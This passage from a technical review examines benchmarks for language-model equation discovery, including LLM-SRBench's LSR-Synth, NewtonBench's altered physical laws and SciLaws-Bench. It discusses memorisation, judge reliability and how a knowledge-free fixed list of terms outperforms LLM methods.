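| GPT-4o-mini | 7.2% |
| Nemotron Ultra 253B | 28.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Next | 33.3% |
| o4-mini | 34.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.1% |

GPT-4.1 found about 39 of the 111 equations in LSR-Transform without any data. The best method in the original study found 35, using the full data table and a thousand model calls per problem. A score in the thirties is therefore no longer evidence that a system has inferred anything from data. The comparison doesn't show that data are useless, because the earlier method used a weaker model.

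Zheng and colleagues print o4-mini's answer to the oscillator problem, which the model produced without any data. It wrote down the oscillator's kinetic and potential energy, averaged them over one cycle to get ¼m(ω² + ω₀²)x², and solved for m. The model derived the final formula from remembered physics rather than reciting it. This is respectable reasoning, but the benchmark was supposed to measure reasoning from data.

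Even the five newer models in the table are from 2025. GPT-6's cold recall of the original Feynman equations has since reached 76%. A model that can recall an equation can usually rearrange it, so the figure for current models is probably well above 35%. A filter based on what an 8-billion-parameter model can solve was certain to become outdated quickly.

*SR-Scientist* dropped LSR-Transform from its evaluation for the same reason. It reports that the agent reached a very small error on nearly half the problems after its first iteration. This result is weaker evidence than the test without data, because one iteration allowed up to 25 rounds of work with the table. Most later results therefore concern LSR-Synth.

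### Letting the model analyse the data

Unlike LLM-SR, whose language model never works with the data directly, *SR-Scientist* gives its model two tools. One runs any Python code the model writes to study the data, for example to compute averages or examine a formula's errors. The other takes a skeleton, fits its constants and reports the error. The model decides when to use each. After 25 rounds it starts over with a few of its best equations as examples, and it does this up to 40 times, for about 1,000 model calls per problem.

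These tests used a stricter numeric standard than the original 10% tolerance. A formula passed if its predictions were within 1% of the true values after the worst 5% of points were discarded. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the agent passed on 63.6% of 129 problems. LLM-SR's best result with any model was 41.1%, and PySR scored 29.5%. The problem count is one higher than in the published benchmark because the released data include an extra physics problem.

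The data-analysis tool was responsible for much of this. Without it, the score with GPT-OSS-120B fell from 63.6% to 35.7%. That model tended to analyze the leftover errors and sometimes worked out constants directly from the data. With GLM-4.5-Air, which mostly used the other tool, removing data analysis lowered the score by less than two points.

Symbolic accuracy stayed very low. GLM-4.5-Air did best, recovering the correct equation in ten of 129 problems (7.8%), while GPT-OSS-120B recovered 7.0%. The 63.6% numeric accuracy was GPT-OSS-120B's, so quoting it alongside 7.8% combines results from two models. Roughly nine in ten of the GPT-OSS-120B formulas that passed the numeric test must have had the wrong form.

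The team also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on 1,024 new problems, rewarding it for accurate formulas. Its score rose from 32.3% to 40.9%. Two of the researchers checked that no training equation duplicated a test equation, but both sets were made the same way. A language model proposed known and novel terms for the same four subjects, and the researchers added the terms together. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model learning what such equations look like.

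Papers from 2026 report further improvements, though not always in a form that permits comparison. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026), a language model suggests terms, and the method fits a weighted sum of them and drops those whose removal does the least harm. With GPT-4o-mini and a fixed budget of 300,000 tokens, it had the best average rank among seven methods for numeric accuracy within 10%, at 1.12. For symbolic accuracy, all seven had average ranks between 1.16 and 1.35. Averages this close to 1 require the methods to tie on most problems, presumably because nearly all of them fail.

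In *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) adjust the language model's weights during the search and penalise it for writing terms that turn out to have tiny coefficients. They report recovering more true equations than any method they compared it with.

### Split votes

The model judge's errors matter more because symbolic scores are low. GPT-4o, the judge, agrees with people 94.6% of the time, but if a method truly recovered 8% of equations and the judge wrongly accepted 3% of the remaining formulas, about a quarter of the credited recoveries would be false.

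Shojaee and colleagues offer a second check on the judge by showing that methods with higher symbolic accuracy also predicted better outside the training range. This gives some support to the broad ranking of methods, but it doesn't validate individual verdicts, since a stronger method is likely to do better on both measures anyway.

Scores from different judging procedures don't match well either. Using GPT-4o-mini, LLM-SR recovered more than 13% of the equations in LSR-Synth when GPT-4o judged each answer once. Under the ten-vote procedure in *SR-Scientist*, it recovered at most 5.4%, even with much stronger models. PySR's score instead rose from under 2% to 4.7%. The runs also differed in other ways, so the judging may not fully explain these differences.

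The clearest evidence that LLM judges can be inconsistent comes from *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, a July 2026 audit by Yao, Yin and colleagues. (The SymbolicLM paper, whose first author is also named Yao, is a separate work.) They had GPT-OSS-120B judge 4,128 formulas ten times each. It accepted 445 unanimously, rejected 2,870 unanimously, and split on the other 813. Overall symbolic accuracy would be 11% if splits counted as failures and 30% if they counted as successes. Yao and colleagues count them as failures, which biases their scores downwards.

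Their prompt, taken from *SR-Scientist*, is lenient in another way. It asks whether any choice of constants would make the submitted formula equivalent to the true one, so a formula with superfluous terms passes because their coefficients could be zero. Symbolic accuracy by this rule means that the answer contains the right form, but a person might still have to find it among the extra terms.

### A list of terms that ignores the subject

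The main purpose of the audit was to find out how much LSR-Synth scores owe to a language model's scientific knowledge. Yao and colleagues built a method with no such knowledge and ran it on the same 129 problems. It starts from a fixed list of terms. For each variable v, the list contains

v, v², v³, sin(av), cos(av), exp(av), exp(−av), log(|v| + a), √|v| and |v|^a

where a is a constant to be fitted. For problems with several variables, the list adds products such as v₁v₂ and exp(−av₁)v₂. This gives 10 terms for one variable, 30 for two and 60 for three. The operators come from the published settings of LaSR, and the program never sees what the variables mean.

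The search is greedy, which means that it takes the best single step each time and never goes back:

1. Take up to 800 rows of the training data and begin with a weighted sum of the plain variables.
2. Try adding each unused term from the list. For each trial, refit all the constants in the formula together, from ten starting points.
3. Keep the term that reduces the error most.
4. Repeat for up to five rounds. Stop early if the best term improves the error by less than 0.1%, or if almost no error remains.

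The reaction rate −kA + k_f A^0.33 is one of the benchmark's simpler targets. The program starts with c₁t + c₂A and tries the 28 other terms. With |A|^a, it fits the data perfectly once a reaches 0.33 and the coefficient of t falls to zero, so the search ends after one round.

The table compares this fixed list's results, averaged over four runs, with the best published figures for each measure.

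| Method | Within 1% | Within 0.1% | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| uDSR | 29.5% | 12.4% | 0.8% |
| PySR | 29.5% | 14.5% | 4.7% |
| LaSR | 16.0% | 10.1% | not reported |
| LLM-SR | 41.1% | 18.1% | 5.4% |
| SR-Scientist | 63.6% | 49.4% | 7.8% |
| Fixed list | 77.7% | 62.6% | 19.8% |

A method that uses no knowledge of chemistry or physics beat every language-model method in the table on every measure. With a narrower list of terms that left out cosines and free powers, it still reached 70.0% within 1%. Even a version of SINDy, which can't adjust constants inside its terms, reached 55.8% in a single run, well above LLM-SR.

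PySR uses practically the same operators and did far worse, so the operators alone can't explain the result. The form of the search probably matters more. The fixed-list program assumes that the answer is a sum of fairly simple terms, and the makers of LSR-Synth built its equations by adding terms together. The assumption is reasonable, since chemists and biologists usually write rates as sums, but it suits this benchmark unusually well. The same assumption may have helped the method of Saveliev and colleagues, which also fits sums. Yao and colleagues say that the computing budgets differed and that their result doesn't show the fixed list to be a better general method.

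### Adding a language model's suggestions

To test whether a language model could add anything to the high-scoring fixed list, Yao and colleagues ran the same search on three lists. The first was the fixed list. For the second, a language model proposed 14 terms and the program added up to 20 products. The third combined the two. The model received the variable names, a description of the subject, the ranges of the data and some computed features, such as whether the output levels off, but no rows of the table.

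In an anonymised condition, the model saw the same numerical information as before, but with labels such as x₁ and no description of the subject. The researchers also repeated the union test with a deliberately poor list that contained only powers and products. Below, "strict recovery" means that a formula matches the data almost exactly, with a normalised error below 10⁻⁸ on both the ordinary and out-of-range test points.

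| Source of the terms | Within 1% | Strict recovery | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 77.7% | 39.5% | 19.8% |
| Model, with names | 49.8% | 13.8% | 8.1% |
| Model, anonymised | 41.1% | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| Fixed list + model with names | 77.3% | 39.3% | 18.8% |
| Fixed list + anonymised model | 77.7% | 40.9% | 20.2% |
| Powers and products only | 27.5% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| Powers and products + model with names | 58.1% | 16.7% | 10.1% |
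| Powers and products + anonymised model | 49.8% | 11.8% | 5.0% |

Adding the model's suggestions to the full list made practically no difference. Over the four runs, the model's terms led to 257 successes within 1%, and the fixed list had already succeeded in 254 of those cases. The other three successes disappeared when the lists were combined. A larger list can hurt a greedy search, because a term that looks good early may lead to a worse final result. Older single runs with four different models gave similar results. For example, adding GPT-4.1's suggestions gained two problems and lost none, while adding GLM-4.6's gained one and lost four.

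With names, the symbolic accuracy of the model's own list tripled, from 2.7% to 8.1%. So the model was using knowledge of the subject, but the fixed list already contained most of what that knowledge supplied.

The results for the poor list confirm that the union test can detect a contribution when there is one. Adding the model's terms more than doubled the share of problems solved within 1%. The terms proposed with names raised the score by 31 points, and the anonymised terms still raised it by 22. The prompt told the model to cover exponentials, logarithms, sines and powers, so much of the improvement needed no knowledge of science.

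The audit tested language models only as suppliers of terms, so it did not measure how well SR-Scientist's agent examines the data and revises its ideas. But the agent gained most from writing code to analyse numbers, which is closer to what the fixed-list program does than to recalling scientific principles.

### When the right function is missing

If the fixed list succeeds because it contains the right terms, removing those terms should make it fail. Yao and colleagues tested this on 15 problems, each depending on exactly one family of functions: exponentials, sines and cosines, logarithms or fractional powers. They removed either the family that appears in the true equation or, as a control, the same number of irrelevant terms.

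Accuracy within 1% fell from 63.3% with the full list to 53.3% without the necessary family. The latter was 10 points below the control, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0 to 21.7 points, so Yao and colleagues treat this result only as a hint. The effect on strict recovery was clearer. It fell from 20.0% to 1.7%, which was 20 points below the control, with an interval from 6.7 to 36.7.

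These numbers may reflect the 1% test more than the list. A program that had lost the one kind of function it needed still passed on more than half of the problems, so it must have approximated the missing function with others.

The chemistry results support this reading. The fixed list can exactly represent only two of the seven invented terms in the chemistry problems, sin(ωA) and A^0.33. It leaves out A²/(1 + βA⁴) and cos(log(A + 1)) because it doesn't put one function inside another. According to the benchmark's published equations, 24 of the 36 problems include a term that the program cannot write. Yet on average it solved almost 33 of the 36 to within 1%, so at least 20 of those successes must have been approximations.

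This weakens the audit's most striking number, the fixed list's 77.7%, which overstates the share of laws it recovered. The true share probably lies between the 19.8% that the judge accepted unanimously and the 39.5% that passed the strict numeric test. But the same objection applies to every other numeric score on LSR-Synth, including SR-Scientist's 63.6%, and the fixed list is still ahead on symbolic accuracy.

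### New formulas from old parts

Yao and colleagues separate three things that people tend to run together when they call a benchmark equation new:

- whether the complete formula has appeared before
- whether its parts are already in a method's search vocabulary
- whether the method can find the right combination within its budget

LSR-Synth controls for recall. No textbook contains −kA + k_f A^0.33 as a rate law, so no model can have memorised it as one. But its two terms are built from A and a power of A, which any general-purpose program already includes. Yao and colleagues call a target "library reachable" if a search that ignores the meaning of the variables can recover it with a stated vocabulary and budget.

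The equations in LSR-Synth had to be plausible to experts and manageable for a solver, which favours familiar functions in simple combinations. An equation can therefore be new to science but easy for an ordinary search to find, and this would have been hard to avoid altogether. Solving such an equation shows that a system can fit and combine terms it has not seen together before. It shows that the system needed scientific knowledge only if a search without that knowledge fails on the same problem.

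Yao and colleagues conclude only that a high total score on LSR-Synth is not enough to show that a language model contributed knowledge beyond a fixed list. They don't conclude that language models are useless for symbolic regression or that LSR-Synth fails to prevent memorisation of whole formulas. Their conclusion applies to the current version of LSR-Synth, the lists they tried and the budgets they set. Other ways of expanding the operators into terms or organising the search might give different results. The test of removing operators covers only 15 problems, and the symbolic scores depend on the judge.

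Ordinary search can solve some problems that the fixed list misses. The researchers took 30 problems that an earlier run of the list had failed to solve and gave them to a genetic program with a larger budget and no language model. It solved between 16 and 21 of them in each of five runs. Yao and colleagues suggest that benchmark developers run such searches before release and label the problems the searches solve. The remaining problems, especially those that need functions or mechanisms withheld from every method's vocabulary, would be a better test of what a language model adds.

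## NewtonBench: experiments in worlds with altered laws

NewtonBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in October 2025 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, changes known laws so that the textbook versions are wrong. LLM-SRBench instead rearranges known laws or combines known terms with invented ones. NewtonBench also requires the model to decide what to measure, whereas LLM-SRBench gives it a finished table of data.

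The benchmark starts from 12 laws, among them Newton's law of gravitation, Coulomb's law, Snell's law, Hooke's law for springs and the Bose–Einstein distribution from quantum physics. Each law has three series of changes, each with an easy, a medium and a hard version, which makes 108 altered laws. Each altered law appears in three settings, for a total of 324 tasks. In one setting the model measures the law directly, and in the other two the law is part of a larger system of equations.

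### Changing the law of gravity

One series for Newton's law runs as follows:

| Version | Law | Units of the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | F = Gm₁m₂ / r² | N·m² / kg² |
| Easy | F = G′m₁m₂ / r^1.5 | N·m^1.5 / kg² |
| Medium | F = G′(m₁m₂)² / r^1.5 | N·m^1.5 / kg⁴ |
| Hard | F = G′(m₁ + m₂)² / r^1.5 | N·m^1.5 / kg² |

Each row adds one change to the row above. The constant G′ takes whatever units make the right-hand side a force, so every version remains dimensionally consistent. AI Feynman could use units to work out exponents because its tables gave the units of G. That method doesn't work here because G′ is hidden and its units can be adjusted to balance any exponent.

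Zheng and colleagues made the changes by hand. Their rules barred new variables and any change that merely undid the previous one, and required each change to make the law more complex. They did not always follow the last rule. In another series, gravity becomes F = G′m₁/r², which is shorter than the original because the second mass has dropped out. This is still a useful test because the model has to discover that one of its quantities has no effect, which the original Feynman tables never required.

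Some of the altered laws are physically absurd. In one version of the law of heat transfer, the heat is c′/(mΔT^2.5), so it grows without limit as the temperature difference ΔT approaches zero. Zheng and colleagues say they intend such laws as tests of reasoning, not as claims about the real world.

### Doubling the distance

A model may run up to ten rounds of experiments, with up to 20 combinations of inputs in each. Suppose that it faces the easy law of gravity and measures the force at a distance r and again at 2r, with the same two masses. The masses and the constant cancel:

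F(r) / F(2r) = (2r)^1.5 / r^1.5 = 2^1.5 ≈ 2.83

The textbook law would give 4. The exponent is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so two measurements are enough to find the value of 1.5. Doubling m₁ reveals its exponent in the same way, since the force doubles under the easy law and quadruples under the medium one. BACON.4 also varied one quantity at a time, but its programmers decided which quantities and values it could try.

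A model that makes only one comparison can mistake the hard law for a simple power of m₁. With both masses at 1, doubling m₁ multiplies the force by 3²/2² = 2.25, which suggests an exponent of about 1.17. If m₁ starts at 10 and m₂ stays at 1, doubling m₁ multiplies the force by 21²/11², or about 3.64. No single exponent fits both results, so the law can't be a simple power of m₁.

### Sound in a box

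In the two system settings, the model cannot observe the law's output. One example concerns the speed of sound. The model chooses the temperature T of a gas, its molar mass M, its adiabatic index γ (a property of the gas) and the distance d to a wall. The simulation sends out a pulse and reports only how long the echo takes to return:

t = 2d / v

The model has the principle behind this equation but not the law for v. In the textbook law, v = √(γRT/M), so quadrupling the gas's absolute temperature halves the echo time. In one altered version, v = √(γR′T²/M), and the same change cuts the time to a quarter. The model must either convert each echo time into a speed before looking for the law, or look for a formula that combines the distance with the reciprocal of v.

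The simple systems contain 1.75 extra equations on average and the complex ones 2.42, but these counts are a poor guide to difficulty. Models found 58.1% of the altered versions of Fourier's law of heat conduction in the simple setting and 2.3% in the complex one. For the altered laws of sound, the rate fell only from 60.4% to 45.0%, even though the complex sound system has two extra equations and the complex Fourier system has one. All nine altered Fourier laws are plain products of powers, so the laws themselves can't have been the main obstacle.

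### Scores in 2025 and 2026

A submission counts as correct if a model judge finds it equivalent to the true law, ignoring the values of constants. Exponents must match exactly, so r^2.02 does not count as r². The chosen judge, Nemotron Ultra, matched a person's verdicts on 98.3% of 120 test pairs. GPT-4.1 did equally well. One of its two listed errors was accepting a base-10 logarithm in place of a natural one, but that verdict was arguably right, because the two differ only by a constant factor, which the judge is instructed to ignore.

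In the first version of the paper, GPT-5 averaged 72.9% over all tasks but only 29.9% on the hardest ones, which place hard laws inside complex systems. A December 2025 revision gives 75.9% and 40.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second, with 65.0% and 13.9%, and every other model scored below 5% on the hardest tasks. The three models that do not reason at length before answering averaged under 10%. The conference abstract still describes the ability as "clear but fragile".

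Published NewtonBench scores for 2026 models seem to cover only the smaller ones. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these with a method called EpiCompass, which keeps a tree of the model's hypotheses and the evidence for and against each. The model proposes four candidates at a time and must check its answer against the whole record before submitting it. The table compares the paper's best result with two from the original NewtonBench study.

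| Setting and law | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 with code | Muse-Glimmer-30B with EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, easy | 98.6% | 92.4% | 94.4% |
| Direct, medium | 88.2% | 93.7% | 90.3% |
| Direct, hard | 66.7% | 72.9% | 70.8% |
| Simple system, easy | 90.3% | 90.3% | 97.2% |
| Simple system, medium | 79.9% | 77.1% | 83.3% |
| Simple system, hard | 48.6% | 54.2% | 51.4% |
| Complex system, easy | 61.8% | 71.5% | 83.3% |
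| Complex system, medium | 37.5% | 43.1% | 61.1% |
| Complex system, hard | 13.9% | 31.2% | 16.7% |
| Average | 65.0% | 69.6% | 72.1% |

A 30-billion-parameter model now matches the leading models of 2025 on most of the grid, though not on GPT-5's hardest tasks. It averaged 66.5% even without EpiCompass. Scores also clearly depend on the set-up. In the same study, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.7% in an ordinary agent loop and 53.0% with EpiCompass, while the much older Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored 48.3% in the original experiments. This doesn't show that the newer model is worse at physics, and small differences between the two studies mean little.

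Stronger models have scored low on other tests with altered physics. *DiscoverPhysics* requires both a working law and an explanation in words. Claude Opus 4.7 passed on 26.4% of first attempts and GPT-5.5 on 21.7%, although GPT-5.5 predicted the motion more accurately. With five attempts, Claude's rate rose to 50.0%. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) sets its problems in a world where force equals mass times velocity, so a body stops as soon as nothing pushes it. Out of five trials each, Claude Opus 4.7 passed three, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini 3.1 Pro one.

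*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) is the most open-ended of these tests. It places a model in a simulated room with three movable balls. Most rooms break one ordinary law of physics, and one room obeys ordinary physics as a control. All three tests differ too much from NewtonBench for their results to predict how the strongest models of 2026 would score on it.

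### One part in ten thousand

Real measurements contain errors, so Zheng and colleagues added random noise to the experimental results GPT-5-mini received, at levels of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The lowest level cut its accuracy by 13 to 15% (12 to 16% in the revision), and accuracy kept falling as the noise grew, but the numeric fit of its formulas hardly changed. Accuracy fell by the same amount with or without access to code.

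An error this small should be harmless for a simple power law. If the noise is a fraction of the output, a level of 0.0001 shifts the exponent by about 0.0002 when it is estimated from two readings, one at twice the distance of the other, and anyone who gets 1.5002 will round it to 1.5. At a noise level of 0.1, the same two readings could easily give 1.3 or 1.7, so the model would have to average many readings.

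Some of the altered laws, however, contain terms so small that even the lowest noise level hides them. One is the frequency of a damped oscillator,

ω = √(k/m − b/(2m²))

where k is the stiffness of the spring, m the mass and b the damping. Near the middle of the benchmark's test ranges (k = 1,000, m = 1 and b = 0.1), the damping term changes the frequency by only 0.0025%, a quarter of the smallest noise level. A model could still find the term by choosing a weak spring and strong damping, but it would have to know that it should look. Damped oscillators make up only a twelfth of the tasks, so they can't account for the whole loss. Most likely, GPT-5-mini also relied on exact agreement to recognise the right formula, and noise makes a near miss look just as good. That would be a weakness in handling data, not a shortage of information. Only one model took part, so the result may not hold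 for language models in general.

### When a code interpreter hurts

Zheng and colleagues ran every model with and without a tool for executing Python code. The tool helped the models that scored below about 40% without it and slightly hurt those that scored higher.

| Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% | 37.6% |
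| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5 | 72.9% | 69.6% |

Most of the change appeared as soon as the models were allowed to use code a single time. Zheng and colleagues suggest that weak models mainly lack reliable arithmetic, which code supplies, while strong models use code to fit functions and then settle too early for a formula that is good enough. Consistent with this, GPT-5-mini used more of its code for fitting than GPT-4.1, which used more for basic calculation.

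Their other evidence is a count of words in the models' reasoning. They count words such as "alternatively" and "what if" as exploration, and words such as "confirm" and "calculate" as exploitation, which means refining the current best idea. The share of exploration words fell sharply for Gemini 2.5 Flash when it gained access to code, and stayed level for Qwen3-235B. The measure is crude because it counts "test" and "investigate" as exploitation, and because a model with access to code will naturally write "calculate" more often. Zheng and colleagues call the observations correlational and "suggestive rather than causal".

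Code is also less broadly harmful than the headline result suggests. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse with it, and on the hardest tasks GPT-5 did slightly better (31.2% with code against 29.9% without). The finding is limited to certain models from 2025, and later models may have learned to use code better.

### How far is an altered law from a known one?

Zheng and colleagues argue that their benchmark rules out memorisation, because the remembered law is always wrong. To check, they asked GPT-4o-mini, Nemotron Ultra and GPT-4.1 to write the laws without any data. All three scored zero, even when they were told that the law differed from the one in our universe. For the medium law of gravity in the table above, GPT-4.1 guessed m₁m₂/r³. By contrast, GPT-4.1 found 35% of the rearranged Feynman equations without data.

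The zero shows that these three older models, at least, can't recite the answer. Memory may still help, because the prompt names the law and every altered version is a close variant of it. Suppose we list 100 single changes to the textbook law, such as a new exponent or a plus sign in place of a times sign. Three changes in a row then give at most a million candidates. A computer could quickly fit the constant in each and compare it with a dozen exact measurements.

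A few of the altered laws are themselves known laws. The easy version of the Bose–Einstein distribution replaces a minus sign with a plus, which gives the form of the Fermi–Dirac distribution for particles such as electrons. Another altered law, v = √(R′T/M), has the form of Newton's formula for the speed of sound, which physicists later corrected.

For many of the laws, the search can be smaller still. Of the 108, 47 are simply a constant times powers of the inputs: 21 of the easy laws, 16 of the medium and 10 of the hard. Taking logarithms turns such a law into a sum,

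log y = β₀ + β₁ log x₁ + β₂ log x₂ + β₃ log x₃

in which the β's after the first are the exponents. With three inputs there are four unknowns, so four well-chosen measurements without noise determine everything. No knowledge of physics is necessary, and neither is the textbook law.

*Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) in effect tested how far this approach gets a weak model. A program took a few measurements, changing one input at a time, and gave the model the fitted exponents. The model then proposed laws, the program measured a few more points, and the model gave its final answer in response to a fresh prompt. With this procedure, GPT-4.1-mini with code recovered 40.3% of medium-difficulty laws measured directly, up from 16.7%, and used 8.6 measurements per problem instead of 22.5.

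The successes came on laws where the regression would be expected to help. If Mandve and Fernando used the first series in the published list, five of their 12 medium laws are products of powers and seven are not. GPT-4.1-mini never recovered seven of the 12 in any configuration, and the four successes they single out (gravity, magnetic force, heat conduction and heat transfer) are all products of powers. Two of their three versions with code succeeded in 10 of 24 attempts, the same number as solving five laws twice each. Mandve and Fernando acknowledge that the regression can supply much of a law's structure, but they changed several things at once and did not test its contribution separately.

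Their results also bear on whether NewtonBench tests the choice of experiments. Two versions of the program chose the points where the model's candidate laws disagreed most, and a third chose points at random. With code, GPT-4.1 recovered 11 of 24 laws from random points and 10 with each of the other two methods. Once the program had varied each input in turn, further planning did little to improve recovery. A budget of up to 200 exact measurements is generous for a law with three inputs, and as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out, the model already knows which variables may matter. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their models only choose the input values, whereas working scientists have to devise the experiment itself.

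The sceptic can also cite the proof that every NewtonBench task has a solution, because it relies on exhaustive search, the same kind of method that found the bell curve in Desmond's test. Zheng and colleagues assume exact measurements, a limited set of possible formulas and surrounding equations that the model can undo. Their procedure undoes those equations, tries every formula in the set, solves for its constants and keeps the only one that fits.

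### Reading the data

A narrower version of Zheng and colleagues' case still holds despite these objections. Even in a small search, a model needs data to select the right neighbour, and it fails if it relies on its memory over its measurements. Some models did this. In one published transcript, a model looking for an altered law of heat transfer submitted the textbook law, mcΔT, after writing "I will assume the simplest form for the ground truth law."

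Yu and colleagues found that such failures were common in 243 NewtonBench runs by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in an ordinary agent loop. In 25.1% of the runs, the model's main error was a claim that its own data did not support, such as a misread or invented result. In another 15.7%, it kept its hypothesis after identifying evidence that conflicted with it. EpiCompass reduced these shares to 19.8% and 9.5%. For this small model, interpreting the results was a larger problem than proposing the right formula.

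So far, ordinary symbolic regression does not explain the scores either. On laws measured directly, PySR recovered fewer than any of the reasoning models, whereas on LSR-Synth a fixed list of terms beat the language models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PySR, because its formulas fitted about as well as those of the reasoning models and the judge rejects an exponent that is slightly off. LLM-SR scored zero for a similar reason until Zheng and colleagues rounded its numbers and simplified its formulas. They did not test the most relevant baseline, a search that starts from the textbook law and changes it step by step. If that search matched GPT-5, the benchmark would measure little beyond recall and persistence. The models' success inside the complex systems would be much better evidence of inference if the search failed there.

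### Keeping the law and hiding the names

*PhysGym*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, addresses the same problem but leaves the laws unaltered and varies how much the model knows about them beforehand. Prior knowledge mattered most on the harder problems, and *PhysGym* reports that reasoning models were better than others at using it to revise their hypotheses.

In PhysGym, an accurate description can lead a model to recall the law, so a high score with meaningful variable names may reflect memory. In NewtonBench, the names suggest a law that is close to the correct one but wrong. A high score therefore requires some use of data, but it doesn't show how much the remembered law helped. Testing models on NewtonBench's altered laws at each of PhysGym's levels of description would measure that directly. If a model found the altered law of gravity as often with inputs called x₁, x₂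 and x₃ as with meaningful names, it would not have needed Newton's version as a starting point.

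## SciLaws-Bench: research data and invented variants of published laws

SciLaws-Bench, which Huang and colleagues released in September 2026, starts from current research. NewtonBench's altered laws, by contrast, do not have to be plausible, and its measurements are exact unless the researchers add noise. The 118 problems in SciLaws-Bench come from fields including astronomy, ecology, materials science and the social sciences, and draw on 381 papers and about eight million data points. A problem qualified only if its data were public, its source gave a closed formula, and at least one published formula predicted better than a naive baseline. Language models did much of the searching and drafting, and people checked the critical steps.

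Each problem comes in two settings. In SciLaws-Real, the model receives a fixed table of research data and must find a formula that predicts better than the published ones. In SciLaws-Parallel, the model starts with no data and runs experiments on a simulator whose hidden law is a published formula with some new structure, usually an extra term.

In 66 of the problems, a single formula with one set of constants must fit all the data. In the other 52, the data fall into groups, such as different crystals, which share a formula but differ in a few of its constants. The real-data setting tests these formulas on groups withheld from the model. The evaluator fits the constants that differ between groups to part of each new group's data, then scores the formula's predictions for the rest.

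### Better than the best published formula

The fit score compares a submission with the strongest published formula for the same problem:

fit = 1 − ½ × (error of the submission / error of the best published formula)

Negative values count as 0. A formula that does as well as the best published one scores 0.5. A formula with half the published error scores 0.75, one that predicts perfectly scores 1, and one with at least twice the published error scores 0. A submission that fails to run also scores 0.

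Most of the error measures are familiar, such as the root mean square error. Some tasks use R², and their score is equivalent to the formula above with 1 − R² as the error. Since 1 − R² depends on squared errors, the averages combine scores that respond differently to the same improvement. Cutting the typical error by 10% raises a score of 0.5 to 0.595 on tasks that use R², but only to 0.55 on tasks that use the root mean square error.

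A score above 0.5 is not necessarily a scientific advance. The prompt gives the model the error measure to minimise and the range of the test inputs, while the scientists who published the older formulas may have cared more about constants with a physical meaning. The benchmark does make the comparison slightly harder for the model by using the published formula that performs best on the test data. There are usually two or three candidates, since the benchmark has 291 formulas for 118 problems.

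### Does it behave like a law?

Huang and colleagues score validity separately from fit. For each problem, they drew up a list of requirements from the source papers. Some concern the formula's behaviour, such as whether its output stays positive, rises with a certain input or approaches a known limit. Others concern its form, such as whether it depends on a variable that the theory requires. A model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, runs the submitted formula on test inputs and reads its code. The validity score is the share of requirements that the formula meets, regardless of how accurate its constants are.

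This is a useful addition to the scores in earlier benchmarks, because it can reject a formula even when the true one is unknown. But it has a conservative bias, because the requirements come from existing papers, and a formula that corrected a mistake in those papers could lose marks.

### A published law with something added

To build a simulator, Huang and colleagues take a published formula and have several language-model agents propose changes to it. One change to a law of earthquake shaking adds a term for the energy that rock absorbs over distance. Proposals that fit the real data poorly or break the scientific requirements are discarded, and a judge picks one of the rest for its plausibility and simplicity. The researchers then fit the new law's constants to the real data.

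The noise is also realistic. They calculate how far the real measurements lie from the hidden law, remove any local trend from these differences, and have the simulator add one of them, drawn from nearby data points, to each reading. If the noise is too strong, they multiply it by

s = min(1, √(V / 9N))

where V is the variance of the law's output and N is the variance of the noise. If the noise has half the standard deviation of the law's output, for example, s is 2/3. The law then accounts for at least 90% of the variance in the readings.

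That guarantee covers the whole law, not the added term. Every proposed change had to fit the same real data as the formula it modified, so some additions may alter the output very little, and the noise could then hide them. A model can average out some of the noise, because it has ten rounds of experiments and can measure each input point three times. Each round can include up to ten points or a tenth of the number of rows in the real training table, whichever is larger.

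The structure score has five levels:

| Score | What the model found |
|---|---|
| 0 | nothing relevant, or an invalid formula |
| 0.25 | the relevant variables or the general trend |
| 0.5 | the published form |
| 0.75 | the published form and most of the added terms |
| 1 | the complete hidden law |

### GPT-6 and the rest

Huang and colleagues tested 14 models. Each had up to 30 turns per problem and could run Python code to analyse the data. These are the average scores for five of them:

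| Model | Fit | Validity | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3% | 82.9% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1% | 81.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9% | 80.8% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 44.0% | 81.3% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6% | 56.0% | 33.5% |

GPT-6's average fit is about what a model would get by matching the best published formula on every task, although the average combines clear wins with complete failures. Its lead is largest in structure, and it recovered the full hidden law in 42% of tasks. On the remaining tasks its structure score must have averaged about 0.53, so it typically found the published form but missed what the benchmark had added.

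Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6, only the structure score improved by a statistically significant amount, rising 14 points. Fit and validity rose by about one point each, which could be chance. DeepSeek-V4 Pro's formulas were about as valid as those of Claude Opus 5.5 but predicted noticeably worse.

### Formulas that fit and formulas that make sense

Huang and colleagues tested whether better-fitting formulas are also more valid by comparing pairs of models on the same problem. In the 9,279 pairs where one formula fitted better, that formula was also more valid 53.6% of the time, counting ties in validity as half. Chance would give 50%. Ties pull the figure towards 50%, so it somewhat understates the link. If half of the pairs were ties, for instance, the better-fitting formula would be more valid in 57% of the rest, which is still a weak link. When the fit scores differed by at least 0.4, agreement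 rose to 66.4%, so a very bad fit does suggest that a formula may be less valid.

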